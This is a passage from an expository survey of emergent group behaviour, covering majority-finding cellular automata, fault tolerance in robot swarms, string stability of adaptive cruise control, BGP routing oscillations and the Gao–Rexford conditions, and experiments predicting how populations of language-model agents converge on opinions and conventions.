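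This method also needs timing, because all the cells must switch rules together after a number of steps that depends on the size of the ring. Cells with extra memory can do without this shared timing. Each cell starts with a token of its own value. The 1-tokens travel right, the 0-tokens travel left, and opposite tokens cancel when they meet, so only tokens of the majority value survive. If each cell also remembers the value of the last token that passed, every cell eventually shows the right answer, whatever the size of the ring.

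Randomness only partly removes the limit. Nazim Fatès found a family of rules in which each cell chooses randomly between the traffic rule and the majority rule at every step. *Density Classification Quality of the Traffic-majority Rules* (2014) analyses how well these rules perform. If cells choose the majority rule rarely enough, errors become as rare as the designer wants, but the ring takes longer to settle. The chance of an error never reaches zero, as *Two-dimensional traffic rules and the density classification problem* (2016) notes.

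## Failures in robot swarms, car following and internet routing

No fixed local rule can always find the majority. In practice a good rule often exists, but the group can still behave in ways its designers did not expect, even when every member follows the rule. This has happened with a robot swarm, cars on cruise control and the networks that make up the internet. In each case the local reasoning was sound, unlike in the handwritten proofs that model checkers refuted, but the designers made a wrong assumption about the other members. Swarm designers assumed that a broken robot stops influencing its neighbours, car makers designed cruise control for following a car at a steady speed, and the designers of internet routing assumed that separately chosen policies would be compatible.

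### Robots that hold back the swarm

Many engineers regard swarms as robust by default, because a swarm has no leader and many spare robots. If each robot fails independently with probability 0.1 and the swarm needs only one working robot, a swarm of ten fails with probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. Bjerknes and Winfield tested this belief in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, using ten e-pucks, small two-wheeled robots, moving towards an infrared beacon.

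Their local rule is based on the alpha algorithm. A robot turns away from anything too close. After 2.5 seconds without having to do so, it turns towards the centre of the swarm, which it estimates from its neighbours' infrared flashes. Robots that can see the beacon keep slightly more distance from their neighbours than robots in the shadow of others, and this makes the whole group drift towards the beacon. A single robot can't head for the beacon, because its sensor detects only whether the beacon is visible, not where it is. The drift needs at least five robots, so the calculation with one survivor is already wrong for this swarm.

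Bjerknes and Winfield then made robots fail on purpose. A dead robot has lost all power. A robot with a partial failure has lost its motors but still senses and flashes. They measured how long the rest of the swarm took to get clear of the failed robots, with ten runs for each case:

| Failure | Average time to get clear (seconds) |
|---|---|
| None (time to move past the same spot) | 328 |
| One dead robot | 387 |
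| Two dead robots | 453 |
| One robot with failed motors | 879 |
| Two robots with failed motors | 1,279, but only 6 of 10 runs reached the beacon |

A dead robot is just an obstacle, but a robot with failed motors keeps flashing, so its neighbours keep turning back towards it and it anchors the swarm. Even in the six successful runs with two such robots, up to three healthy robots stayed behind with them.

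Winfield and Nembrini (2005) had already predicted this in *Safety in Numbers*. They listed six ways a robot in a related swarm could fail and worked out the effect of each on five group behaviours. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect and nine had a minor one. The six serious combinations all involved a robot that stays put while its neighbours still treat it as a working member. Complete loss of power was the least serious failure for the swarm, although it was the worst for the robot itself.

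### Why adding robots makes it worse

Spare robots should help a larger swarm, but a larger swarm also takes longer to get clear of a failed member. Two measurements explain why. The swarm's diameter grows with the square root of the number of robots N, as for any disc of constant density, so it is D√N for some constant D. Its speed falls with the square root of N, so it is C/√N for some constant C. A robot may fail anywhere from the front edge to the back, so on average the swarm has to travel half its diameter to leave the robot behind. This takes

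t = (D√N / 2) ÷ (C/√N) = (D/2C) × N.

The recovery time is proportional to the number of robots. Ten robots took 879 seconds to escape one partial failure, or 87.9 seconds per robot.

More robots may fail while the swarm is recovering. Bjerknes and Winfield assumed that a robot runs for eight hours on average before failing, a figure they took from other researchers' two-year study of 13 robots. They also assumed that the swarm recovers if no more than a tenth of its robots fail during one recovery period, because ten robots always coped with one partial failure but not always with two.

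For 40 robots, recovery takes 40 × 87.9 = 3,516 seconds. The chance that a given robot fails in that time is 1 − e^(−3,516/28,800), or 11.5 per cent, so about 4.6 failures are likely. The swarm tolerates four. The probability of four or fewer failures, which is the swarm's reliability in this model, is 0.51. The same calculation for other sizes gives:

| Robots | Recovery time (seconds) | Expected failures | Tolerated | Reliability |
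|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 879 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 1,758 | 1.2 | 2 | 0.89 |
| 40 | 3,516 | 4.6 | 4 | 0.51 |
| 80 | 7,032 | 17.3 | 8 | below 0.01 |

Doubling the size of the swarm doubles both the number of robots that can fail and the time in which they can fail, so expected failures roughly quadruple, while the number of failures the swarm can tolerate only doubles. With more reliable robots, the problem appears at a larger swarm size. If the average time before a robot fails rises from 8 hours to 24, a swarm can have about 70 robots instead of 20 before its reliability falls below 0.9.

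All these figures are extrapolated from a swarm of ten robots. The study did not test a swarm of 40, and Bjerknes and Winfield acknowledge that the one-tenth limit may not hold for larger groups. The formula for t also describes a swarm moving at its normal speed, whereas the 879 seconds include the delay from anchoring. Using that figure for every size assumes that anchoring multiplies the travel time by the same factor (about 2.7) in a swarm of 40 as in a swarm of ten. The model also counts every breakdown as the worst kind, which makes it pessimistic. The figure of 0.51 is a rough guide at best. The argument about growth is firmer because it requires only that recovery time rise in proportion to N and that the tolerated share stay fixed.

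Recent simulations of a different swarm support the same conclusion. Shefi, Ayali and Kaminka (2025), in *Bugs with Features*, simulated groups of 25 to 60 robots that use cameras to keep a preferred distance from one another. When the same percentage of robots got stuck, larger groups seemed to lose their common direction more easily than smaller ones.

### Finding the broken members

Bjerknes and Winfield concluded that large swarms need something like an immune system, in which healthy robots recognise failed ones and limit their influence. Timmis, Ismail and colleagues developed such a system in *An Immune-Inspired Swarm Aggregation Algorithm for Self-Healing Swarm Robotic Systems* (2016), for robots whose batteries are too low to drive but can still power signalling. Four real e-puck robots kept signalling for 26 to 30 minutes after their wheels stopped.

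In simulations of ten robots using the original rule, the swarm still reached the beacon after two robots failed but stalled after three failed. Sending the nearest healthy robot to share its charge drained the rescuer, and sending three rescuers to each failed robot made them get in one another's way. The successful rule sends only as many rescuers as the missing energy requires, while the other robots treat the group around the failed robot as an obstacle. With this rule, the swarm reached the beacon even after five robots had failed. However, the failed robot has to signal its own fault, and recharging it doesn't help if the problem is a jammed wheel.

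Shefi and colleagues do without the announcement. A moving robot with a camera can't easily tell whether a neighbour is moving, because its own motion shifts the whole image. Their robots therefore pause at random intervals, as locusts do, and flag any neighbour that stays still throughout the pause as a suspect. But two healthy robots that pause at the same time flag each other. When robots always avoided suspects, these false alarms split the swarm into groups heading in different directions. The researchers therefore had each robot treat a suspect as faulty only half the time, at random. With eight of 40 robots stuck, this kept the healthy ones almost as well aligned as perfect detection would have.

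Switching off a faulty robot can cause trouble too. In *Anticipating Degradation*, O'Keeffe (2025) simulated foraging robots whose motors and sensors wear out gradually. Robots that shut down in the field became obstacles, others wore out while driving around them, and the pile-up eventually blocked whole corridors. O'Keeffe also tested having robots return to base for maintenance while they could still drive. With the same fault detector, ten robots in an open arena collected about twice as much this way as when worn robots shut down on the spot. Much of the gain arose because the detector flagged faults too early for shutting down to be worthwhile. With an ideal detector that shut robots down at the best moment, the two strategies did about equally well in most cases.

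Some faults also come and go. *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* argues that existing detection methods would probably respond too slowly to catch them.

 
That 2025 paper builds instead on swarms that organise themselves into temporary hierarchies, in which some robots briefly coordinate others.

### Cars that follow well and lines that don't

Adaptive cruise control measures the distance and speed of the car ahead and keeps a set time gap behind it. Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, distinguish two kinds of stability. A system is locally stable if a car following a leader at constant speed always settles at the set gap. It is string stable if a disturbance doesn't grow as it passes down a line of cars.

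A car can have local stability without string stability. If each car's slowdown is 10 per cent larger than that of the car ahead, each car still recovers smoothly once the car ahead is steady, but the tenth follower slows about 2.6 times as much as the leader (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6).

One of the simplest models shows when this happens. A car aims for a speed equal to its gap divided by T, the time gap its driver has chosen, and approaches that speed at a rate set by its response time τ:

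dv/dt = (gap/T − v) / τ.

This car is locally stable for any positive T and τ. Now let the leader's speed rise and fall slightly in regular waves, with frequency ω in radians per second. The follower's speed varies in the same rhythm, and the size of its waves relative to the leader's is

1 / √[1 + T(T − 2τ)ω² + T²τ²ω⁴].

If T is at least 2τ, the expression under the root is never below 1, so no wave grows. If T is smaller, the middle term is negative and outweighs the last one for slow waves, so these waves grow. With a response time of 1 second and a time gap of 1.2 seconds, waves that repeat every 11 seconds grow by 9 per cent at each car. The gap shrinks before the follower reacts, so the follower has to slow down more than the leader did to restore the distance.

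### Road tests of cruise control

*Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2019) reports tests of seven 2018 car models from two makers over more than 1,200 miles. In most of the tests, one car with cruise control followed a lead car through planned changes of speed. The makers don't publish their control software, so the team fitted a model to the recorded motion. It was like the model above, with an extra term for relative speed and a sensor delay. The fitted model was string unstable for all seven cars, at both the shortest and the longest following distance.

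They checked this on the road for one car model. A computer-controlled car led seven identical cars at 50 miles per hour, with their cruise control set to the shortest following distance, and then slowed to 44. Each car braked harder than the one ahead. The last dropped below 25 miles per hour, the lowest speed at which its cruise control works, so the system switched off and the driver had to take over. The slowdown had grown from 6 miles per hour to 25, an average increase of about 23 per cent per car. The fitted model had predicted a milder slowdown that would not have switched the system off, so the pairwise tests understated the problem.

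Other tests also found instability. Korbmacher and colleagues describe a trial in which seven automated cars drove almost 500 kilometres on public roads, and lines of more than three or four became too unstable. Ciuffo, Mattas and colleagues (2021), in *Requiem on the positive effects of commercial adaptive cruise control*, reported instability in a test of ten cars in Hungary. *Oscillation growth in mixed traffic flow* (2022) lists a trial with ten cruise-control followers whose instability was not inherent in cruise control but depended on how each maker had programmed the system. Donà, Mattas and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Issues in Adaptive Cruise Control System and Traffic Implication*, warned that current cars may fail even a simpler stability test for short lines.

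It is less clear whether human drivers do better. In a 2008 Japanese experiment, 22 people driving round a circular track produced a jam without any obstacle. But Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics*, report that a line of 25 human drivers on a straight road in Hefei, China, damped disturbances. They suggest that people leave disproportionately large gaps above roughly 24 kilometres per hour, and that these gaps absorb small slowdowns.

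Their comparison with cruise control is weaker, because they simulated the automated line using Gunter's fitted values for one system. Speeds varied about five times as much in the simulated line as in the human one, but the simulated cars' typical acceleration was over 6 metres per second squared. That is close to continuous emergency braking, which suggests that the model exaggerates the variation. The experiment is good evidence that some human lines are stable, but it doesn't reliably show how much worse a real automated line would be.

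### Making each car string stable

The direct fix is to require every car to be string stable. In the simple model, this means a time gap of at least twice the response time. The requirement is local, since it can be tested with two cars. It covers lines of any length because a wave can't grow along the line if no car amplifies it.

Longer time gaps reduce the number of cars a lane can carry. If cars are 5 metres long and travel at 30 metres per second, a lane can carry about 3,090 cars per hour with a time gap of 1 second, but only about 1,660 with a gap of 2 seconds. Makers could shorten the response time instead of lengthening the gap, but Korbmacher and colleagues attribute the slow response of current systems to a preference for a smooth and comfortable ride.

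Exchanging data by radio also helps, because cars can react before the gap changes. In one four-car test that Korbmacher and colleagues review, radio links stabilised a line that was unstable with ordinary cruise control. Radio may not be necessary, though. Donà, Mattas and colleagues (2022) found in *Multianticipation for string stable Adaptive Cruise Control and increased motorway capacity* that following the motion of two cars ahead by radar is enough for string stability in a wide range of scenarios.

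Traffic can improve without every car complying. On a circular track with 21 cars, a single controlled car that kept a large gap dissolved the waves. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, tested the idea on a busy four-lane motorway near Nashville, where one automated car in one lane measurably reduced the variation in speed around it.

*Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles* (October 2026) describes a design that keeps cars a small fixed distance apart. Disturbances grow from car to car with fixed gaps, and the design handles this instability by limiting the length of the line. Simulations of 30 identical cars measure how fast the controller's peak acceleration demand rises along the line, so a designer can stop adding cars before the last one reaches its physical limit. The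 guarantee holds only below a certain number of agents, which is the opposite of an emergence threshold.

### Routes that never settle

The internet joins tens of thousands of separately run networks, and no central authority chooses the routes between them. Under the Border Gateway Protocol, each network tells its neighbours which path it currently uses to reach a destination. It chooses locally, picking the path its own policy ranks highest among those its neighbours currently offer. Each path lists every network along it, so a network can reject any path that would lead back through itself.

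Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong analysed what happens when policies conflict in *The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing* (2002). Suppose that networks 1, 2 and 3 each have a direct link to a destination and links to one another. Network 1 prefers to go through 2, network 2 through 3, and network 3 through 1, but only if that neighbour has a direct route. Otherwise each uses its own direct link. If all three start on their direct links and change one at a time, the following can happen:

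| Step | Network that changes | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | direct | direct | direct |
| 1 | 1 | via 2 | direct | direct |
| 2 | 2 | via 2 (lost) | via 3 | direct |
| 3 | 1 | direct | via 3 | direct |
| 4 | 3 | direct | via 3 (lost) | via 1 |
| 5 | 2 | direct | direct | via 1 |
| 6 | 1 | via 2 | direct | via 1 (lost) |
| 7 | 3 | via 2 | direct | direct |

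Step 7 restores the arrangement of step 1, so the changes can repeat forever. Changing the order of moves can't end them, because no stable arrangement exists. In a stable arrangement, a network would use its direct link exactly when the next network round the ring does not. Direct and indirect routes would therefore have to alternate round the ring, which is impossible with three networks.

When only two networks each prefer to go through the other, their routes can alternate, but there are also two stable arrangements. Which one occurs depends on which network chooses its route first. *BGP Wedgies* (2005), by Griffin and Geoff Huston, describes real cases in which a failure can push routing into a stable arrangement that the operators didn't intend and can't easily undo.

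Griffin and colleagues proved that routing always settles if there is no ring of networks in which each prefers a path through the next network over a path of its own. But checking for such rings requires knowing every network's policy, and most companies keep theirs confidential. Even when all the policies are known, deciding whether a stable arrangement exists is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

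### The Gao–Rexford conditions

Lixin Gao and Jennifer Rexford found a way round this in *Stable Internet Routing Without Global Coordination* (2001). They started from the contracts between networks. A customer pays a provider to carry its traffic, while two peers carry traffic for each other's customers without payment. Gao and Rexford proved that routing settles if three conditions hold:

- **Preference.** A network ranks any route through a customer above any route through a peer or provider.
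- **Export.** It passes on routes learned from a peer or provider only to its customers. It may pass on routes learned from customers to everyone.
- **Structure.** No chain of customer–provider contracts forms a cycle, so no network is indirectly its own provider.

The proof shows in two passes that every network's choice of route settles. Since there is no cycle, the networks can be listed so that every customer comes before its providers. The first pass follows this order, so each network's routes through customers depend only on networks that have already settled. A network that has such a route keeps it, because nothing ranks higher. The rest must use a peer or provider. Peers offer only their customer routes, which are now fixed. The second pass goes through the list in reverse, so each provider settles before its customers, which then settle too. The argument holds for any starting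 routes and any number of networks, and also after a link fails, since removing a link can't create a cycle.

The conditions exclude the ring of three. Suppose the destination is a customer of all three networks. Each network prefers a neighbour's route to its own customer route, which the preference condition allows only if the neighbour is also a customer. Network 2 is then a customer of 1, 3 of 2, and 1 of 3, which forms a cycle. Now suppose the destination is a provider of all three. Under the export condition, network 2 can offer its route to network 1 only if 1 is its customer. The same reasoning applies to the other two pairs, so the customer relationships again form a cycle.

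Networks have commercial reasons to meet the two local conditions. Routes through customers bring in money, and a network that carried traffic between two of its providers would pay both of them. Even so, operators don't always comply. Anwar and colleagues (2015), in *Investigating Interdomain Routing Policies in the Wild*, measured paths from thousands of places and found that standard models of this kind failed to explain 14 to 35 per cent of routing decisions. Some of these decisions only looked like violations because the researchers' map of contracts was incomplete. Others had ordinary causes, such as a network announcing different destinations to different neighbours. A violation doesn't have to cause instability, since the conditions are sufficient for stability but not necessary.

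Mistakes with the export condition do more visible damage. In June 2019, a Pennsylvania metals company passed routes from one of its providers to another, Verizon, which accepted and spread them further. Traffic for Cloudflare and other large services was sent over links with far too little capacity. Routing settled, but on bad paths. RFC 9234, a technical standard from 2022, lets the routers at each end of a link declare whether they belong to a customer, provider or peer, so they can block such leaks automatically.

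### Who has to act, and what they need to know

These repairs differ in how much a member must know about the others. A car maker needs to know only how its own car responds to the one ahead. But it has little motive to fix a car that amplifies disturbances, because the car inconveniences the drivers behind it rather than its owner. A regulator could fix this by requiring the two-car test for every new model.

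In routing, networks mostly have an incentive to follow the rules, but no network can verify alone that the structural condition holds, meaning that no chain of customer-provider contracts forms a cycle. A cycle is unlikely as long as providers tend to be larger than their customers. If a few networks did form one, the theorem would no longer apply, even if each of them followed both local conditions.

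The swarm has no comparable theorem. Its healthy robots already follow their rule, which works only because it draws them towards their neighbours. They must recognise a stuck robot before they can ignore it, and false alarms can break up the group. Detecting stuck robots therefore makes failure less likely but doesn't rule it out. In averaging, by contrast, the filter against hostile agents is proven to work for a stated number of them.

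A failing robot could limit the disruption by switching off its flashing signal when its wheels stop responding, which would turn a partial failure into a complete one. A complete failure held up ten robots for 387 seconds, compared with 879 seconds for a partial failure. In the Bjerknes–Winfield model, that change alone raises the reliability of 40 robots from 0.51 to about 0.94. It relies on the robot detecting that its wheels have stopped, and on the part that switches off the signal still working.

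## Predicting populations of AI agents from the behaviour of one

The behaviour of an agent built on a large language model comes from its training and its prompt, not from a rule that an engineer wrote down, as it does in a robot, a cruise control or a router. Reading the prompt doesn't reveal how the agent will respond to its neighbours, but the agent is unusually easy to experiment on. A researcher can describe a situation in a prompt, put the same question to the model hundreds of times and record how often it gives each answer. Researchers then treat these frequencies as the agent's local rule and work out what a whole population would do, by simulation or with mean-field theory. They can rarely measure people's responses this way and usually have to infer them from observation, as Baumann and Starnini (2026) point out in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*.

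### Following the majority

In the simplest experiments, each agent sees everyone else's opinion. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave each agent one of two arbitrary opinions. At each step, an agent picked at random received a list of all the others' opinions and chose its own again, with no memory of earlier steps. Let m be the group's average opinion, which is 1 if everyone holds the first opinion and −1 if everyone holds the second. For nine of the ten models they plotted, the probability of choosing the first opinion was close to

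P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)],

where β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority. Physicists use the same formula for a simple model of a magnet, so its behaviour is well understood. If β is below 1, no lasting majority forms.

Full agreement requires a larger β. When everyone holds the same opinion, the next agent asked disagrees with probability 1/(1 + e^(2β)), or roughly e^(−2β). A group of N agents therefore has about N·e^(−2β) dissenters at any moment, which is fewer than one only if β is above (ln N)/2. This threshold is 1.96 for 50 agents and 3.45 for 1,000. Below it, the time to reach full agreement grows exponentially with group size.

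For most models, β also fell as the group grew, which limited the size of group that could agree in practice. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the experiment with nine models and 100 pairs of meaningful opinions, such as "globalism" and "nationalism". This time the agents had preferences, which add a bias h to the formula:

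P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))].

Suppose β = 2 and h = 0.2. An agent that sees an even split chooses opinion A 69 per cent of the time, so a group that starts evenly split will usually come to favour A. But if the whole group starts on B, each agent initially chooses A only 4 per cent of the time. The group settles with about 94 per cent on B and can stay there for a very long time, despite each agent's bias towards A. If h were above 0.27, the group would leave B and move to A.

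De Marzo and colleagues measured β and h for each model and opinion pair, and used this boundary to predict which groups could get stuck. They then started groups on the disfavoured opinion, using 20 pairs for each model, and the boundary correctly separated the groups that stayed there from those that recovered. The share of pairs on the side where groups can get stuck was more than 60 per cent for Gemma 3 27B, about 60 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and about 30 per cent for GPT-5 Mini.

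Stubborn agents, who never change their opinion, can tip a group that would otherwise stay stuck. In the example with h = 0.2, the theory predicts that about 20 stubborn agents who support B would move a group of 50 from A to B, and that the group would stay at B after the stubborn agents left. In one experiment, 35 stubborn agents permanently changed the opinion of 50 Gemma agents on how to classify gender, but on renewable energy, 225 had only a temporary effect. Across all the models, the observed tipping points were scattered around the predicted ones but matched them well on average.

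De Marzo and colleagues call a group "misaligned" if it holds the opposite of the opinion it would reach from an even start. Misalignment in this sense concerns consistency and need not involve harm, since the pairs of opinions include cats and dogs. They found that an agent's answer to an isolated question doesn't determine what a group of such agents will support.

### Conventions that no agent prefers

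Agents can also reach agreement without seeing the whole group. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) paired agents at random and had each name one of ten letters. Both agents gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt listed its last five encounters but didn't mention that the agent belonged to a population. Groups of 24 still settled on a single letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models.

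Some letters became the convention more often than others, even when the agents had no initial preference. Llama 3.1 70B agents with empty memories, choosing between Q and M, picked each about half the time. The imbalance appeared after two failed encounters. An agent that had played M and then Q, meeting the other letter each time, chose M next 85 per cent of the time, while an agent with the same history but the letters swapped chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. Small asymmetries like this accumulate over many encounters, and M became the convention more often than Q. Testing agents with empty memories would not detect these asymmetries.

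Flint Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn established conventions by adding agents that always used the other letter. The share of these agents needed ranged from 2 per cent (one agent in 48) to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter was established. Llama 3.1 groups that started on the weaker letter switched without any such agents.

In a follow-up study, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) used the measured response to simulate much larger groups, of up to about 10,000 agents. An agent that chooses between two words and remembers up to five encounters can have only 1,365 memory states. They extracted the model's probability of choosing each word in every state, then checked that simulations based on this table matched runs with the real models before simulating the larger groups.

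A group's preference could be stronger than the individual preference, appear where individuals had none, or be the opposite of the individual preference. For instance, individual Llama agents initially preferred "straight" when asked to choose between "straight" and "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Models with nearly identical individual preferences could also produce opposite group results, with two models' populations settling on "her" and two others' on "his".

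Group size mattered because early luck decides the outcome in a small group but averages out in a large one. Above some size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. This threshold was as low as two agents for one combination of model and words, and about 10,000 for another. A trial with a few dozen agents might therefore suggest that either word can win when only one can win in a large deployment. Flint and colleagues derived mean-field equations that explain this effect of group size, and why large Llama populations never reached agreement on two of the word pairs.

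### A thousand agents and one post

On a social network, agents see only their own contacts, and some have many more contacts than others. Baumann and Starnini simulated networks of 1,000 agents, all running the small model Mistral 7B. Each agent decided whether to reshare a political post. The prompt gave the text of the post, stated how many of the accounts the agent follows supported it, and asked for a yes or a no. The measured response is

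f(m, k) = the probability that an agent shares the post when m of the k accounts it follows have shared it.

Baumann and Starnini estimated f from 200 queries for each combination of m and k, with k up to 155. This took about two million queries for each of four posts.

An agent that saw 2 of its 10 contacts share the post shared it at most 1 per cent of the time, while one that saw 20 of 100 share it did so between 20 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post. Many classic models of how behaviour spreads can't account for this difference, because they assume that people respond to the fraction of their contacts who have adopted the behaviour, and that fraction is the same in both cases. The response also depends on the number of contacts, k, so the number of sharers alone isn't enough to predict it either.

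To get from one decision to a cascade, the calculation must allow for repeated chances. A few randomly chosen agents, the seeds, share the post at the start. Every other agent decides again each time another of its contacts shares. Suppose an agent with three contacts would share with probability 0.1 after the first contact does, 0.2 after the second and 0.3 after the third. Once all three have shared, the chance that the agent has done so too is

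1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.50.

In general, this chance is one minus the product of the probabilities of declining. Mean-field theory combines these chances with each agent's number of contacts to find the point at which the cascade stops growing.

Baumann and Starnini tested the effect of ignoring the number of contacts by averaging the measured responses into one curve that depended only on the fraction of contacts who had shared the post. They gave equal weight to every number of contacts that occurred in the network. In a network with a few very well-connected agents, the 11 per cent of agents with ten or more contacts account for 94 per cent of the weight. Because well-connected agents share after seeing a smaller fraction of their contacts do so, the averaged rule predicted that a tiny number of seeds would set off a cascade through the whole network. In the population of language models,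 seeds had to make up between 5.6 and 14.7 per cent of the agents, depending on the post, for the post to reach half of them.

Weighting every k equally is crude and increases the error. But weighting each k by how many agents have it, or by how often a cascade reaches those agents, still left an average error of at least 2.9 percentage points in the final share of agents for every post and network.

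The averaged rule can also underestimate how far a post spreads. When one of an agent's three contacts shared a post stating that everybody should have the right to own a gun, the agent shared it 82 per cent of the time, compared with at most 23 per cent for the other posts. In a sparse network, where agents have two contacts on average, the averaged rule put this probability at 45 per cent and predicted no large cascade. The measured response produced a cascade that reached about 73 per cent of agents from a seed of 1.6 per cent. Because the averaged rule can err in either direction, no single correction factor can fix it.

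The full response f(m, k) closely reproduced the cascades in the language-model populations, including the seed fractions at which they took off. The main exception was a post about defunding the police, which spread slightly earlier than predicted. For that post, the averaged rule was closer on two of the three networks. Baumann and Starnini note that good agreement is expected, because the agents had no memory and saw only the post, m and k, so f describes them completely. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that the method would work for more complicated agents. The failure of the simpler rules is more informative, because it shows how much accuracy a prediction can lose when the measurement omits one thing the agents respond to.

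### Groups that exchange arguments

In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) let agents exchange reasons as well as votes. They ran 9,600 groups of 32 agents for eight rounds, using four small or inexpensive models. The agents voted on competition mathematics problems with two possible answers and on political statements they could accept or reject. For the political statements, each agent's prompt described a person with a particular background and views. For the mathematics, the prompt contained the solution to a different problem. The agents were linked in networks, many of which had both "friendly" and "unfriendly" links. In every round, each agent wrote a two-sentence message to its neighbours, read the messages it received, and voted again. The received messages were grouped under headings for sources the agent tends to agree with and sources it tends to disagree with.

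El and colleagues modelled the votes with a version of the Ising model, in which agents tend to move towards lower "social pressure". Pressure is low when an agent agrees with its friendly neighbours, disagrees with its unfriendly ones and votes in line with its own leaning. If sⱼ is the vote of neighbour j (+1 or −1) and Jᵢⱼ is +1 for a friendly link and −1 for an unfriendly one, agent i votes +1 with probability

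1 / (1 + e^(−h)), where h = β Σⱼ Jᵢⱼsⱼ + gᵢ.

Here gᵢ is the agent's own leaning, estimated from its description and the question. For example, suppose β = 1 and an agent with no leaning has three friendly neighbours who vote +1, +1 and −1, and one unfriendly neighbour who votes −1. The friendly votes add up to 1 and the unfriendly one adds another 1, so h = 2 and the agent votes +1 with 88 per cent probability.

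This simple version often predicted poorly, so they gave friendly and unfriendly links different strengths. They estimated these strengths from votes in groups rather than by questioning agents in isolation, then tested the fitted rule on new questions.

Since most agents keep their vote from one round to the next, predicting that no agent ever changes its vote would look accurate. El and colleagues therefore gave equal weight to changed and unchanged votes, and to positive and negative votes, so that this prediction scores 50 per cent when predicting the next round. The table compares the fitted rule with a simpler one that uses the average vote of the whole group and ignores the network. They tested both rules on random networks that they hadn't used for fitting. In the last two columns, the rules predict all eight rounds from only the votes cast before the discussion.

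| Model | Questions | Next round, group average (%) | Next round, fitted rule (%) | Eight rounds, group average (%) | Eight rounds, fitted rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | political | 59.2 | 86.3 | 57.2 | 77.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | mathematics | 65.3 | 85.0 | 55.5 | 65.9 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | political | 67.9 | 75.1 | 65.8 | 66.8 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | mathematics | 72.7 | 80.8 | 68.3 | 68.4 |
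| Qwen3.5 9B | political | 65.6 | 78.8 | 65.5 | 69.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | mathematics | 73.4 | 85.2 | 61.1 | 64.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | political | 53.6 | 80.8 | 57.4 | 69.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | mathematics | 64.5 | 76.4 | 60.5 | 60.8 |

The fitted rule was clearly better at predicting the next round, but over eight rounds its lead shrank, and for Gemma and Llama on mathematics it almost disappeared. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because four runs of the same group on the same question often ended differently. The rule was better at predicting the mix of outcomes, such as how many groups would keep or overturn their first majority. Its predicted shares were off by an average of about 3 percentage points for mathematics and 5 for politics.

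El and colleagues also tested the rule on three kinds of network other than the random ones used to fit it, though only with GPT-4o-mini. The rule remained the best method in nearly every comparison. Its accuracy was between 85 and 98 per cent for the next round and between 60 and 89 per cent over eight rounds.

The fitted strengths help explain why most groups moved towards consensus. Friendly neighbours strongly attracted an agent in every case. Unfriendly neighbours were supposed to repel it, but in six of the eight combinations of model and question type they weakly attracted it. Two opposing camps are hard to sustain without repulsion.

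On mathematics, discussion helped all four models, with wrong majorities becoming right more often than right ones became wrong. On politics, the share of groups with a right-leaning majority rose from 75 to 96 per cent for Gemma, from 52 to 67 for Qwen and from 30 to 37 for GPT-4o-mini, while Llama stayed near 53. The agents weren't prompted to shift right. El and colleagues also balanced the statements so that agreeing was right-leaning for half and left-leaning for the other half, so a tendency to agree with any statement can't by itself explain the shift. But the result comes from only 12 statements, selected because the models gave varied answers to them, so it may not hold for political questions in general.

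### Stronger models, memory and tools

Most of these experiments used models far weaker than current ones. El and colleagues ran one test with stronger models, using 64 agents split equally between GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The fitted rule predicted the next round with 82 per cent accuracy on politics and 80 per cent on mathematics. Over eight rounds of mathematics, however, it scored 67 per cent, lower than the group average's 71 per cent. The test had only one run per question and used the same network for fitting and testing, so it provides some evidence that the approach extends to stronger models but none that it would work on new networks of them.

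The experiments also limited how much the models could reason. El and colleagues asked for a "gut answer" with no working, even on mathematics. In their later study, De Marzo and colleagues switched off extended reasoning or set it to the minimum. An agent that reasons at length before answering may respond to its neighbours quite differently, and its responses cannot be inferred from these quick answers.

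Memory makes the response much harder to measure. With two words and a memory of five encounters, Flint and colleagues had 1,365 states to cover. With a memory of ten encounters there would be 1.4 million, and with ten words and a memory of five there would be about ten billion. The same growth limits model checking. An agent that keeps notes in ordinary language has no manageable list of states, so researchers would have to guess which features of its memory matter. Baumann and Starnini suggest adding features one at a time until predictions match simulations of the full population. That might work, but the method was supposed to make those simulations unnecessary.

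None of the agents in these studies had tools. They chose between words or opinions, or wrote short messages. An agent that can edit files or run programs also changes the environment in which the others act, and measuring how one agent responds to a list of its neighbours' votes would not capture that influence.

The wording of the prompts may also have affected the results. In both studies of conventions, the prompt asked the model to predict the next move of a "Player 1" instead of playing the game itself, partly to avoid triggering its safety training. The measured rule therefore describes how the model expects a player to act, which may differ from how it would act as the player. Baumann and Starnini told their agents to try to maximise engagement, used a single prompt, and didn't test whether rewording the post about guns would change its unusual result. There is stronger evidence for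 majority-following, because De Marzo and colleagues tested it with five versions of the prompt on three models and found it to be stable.

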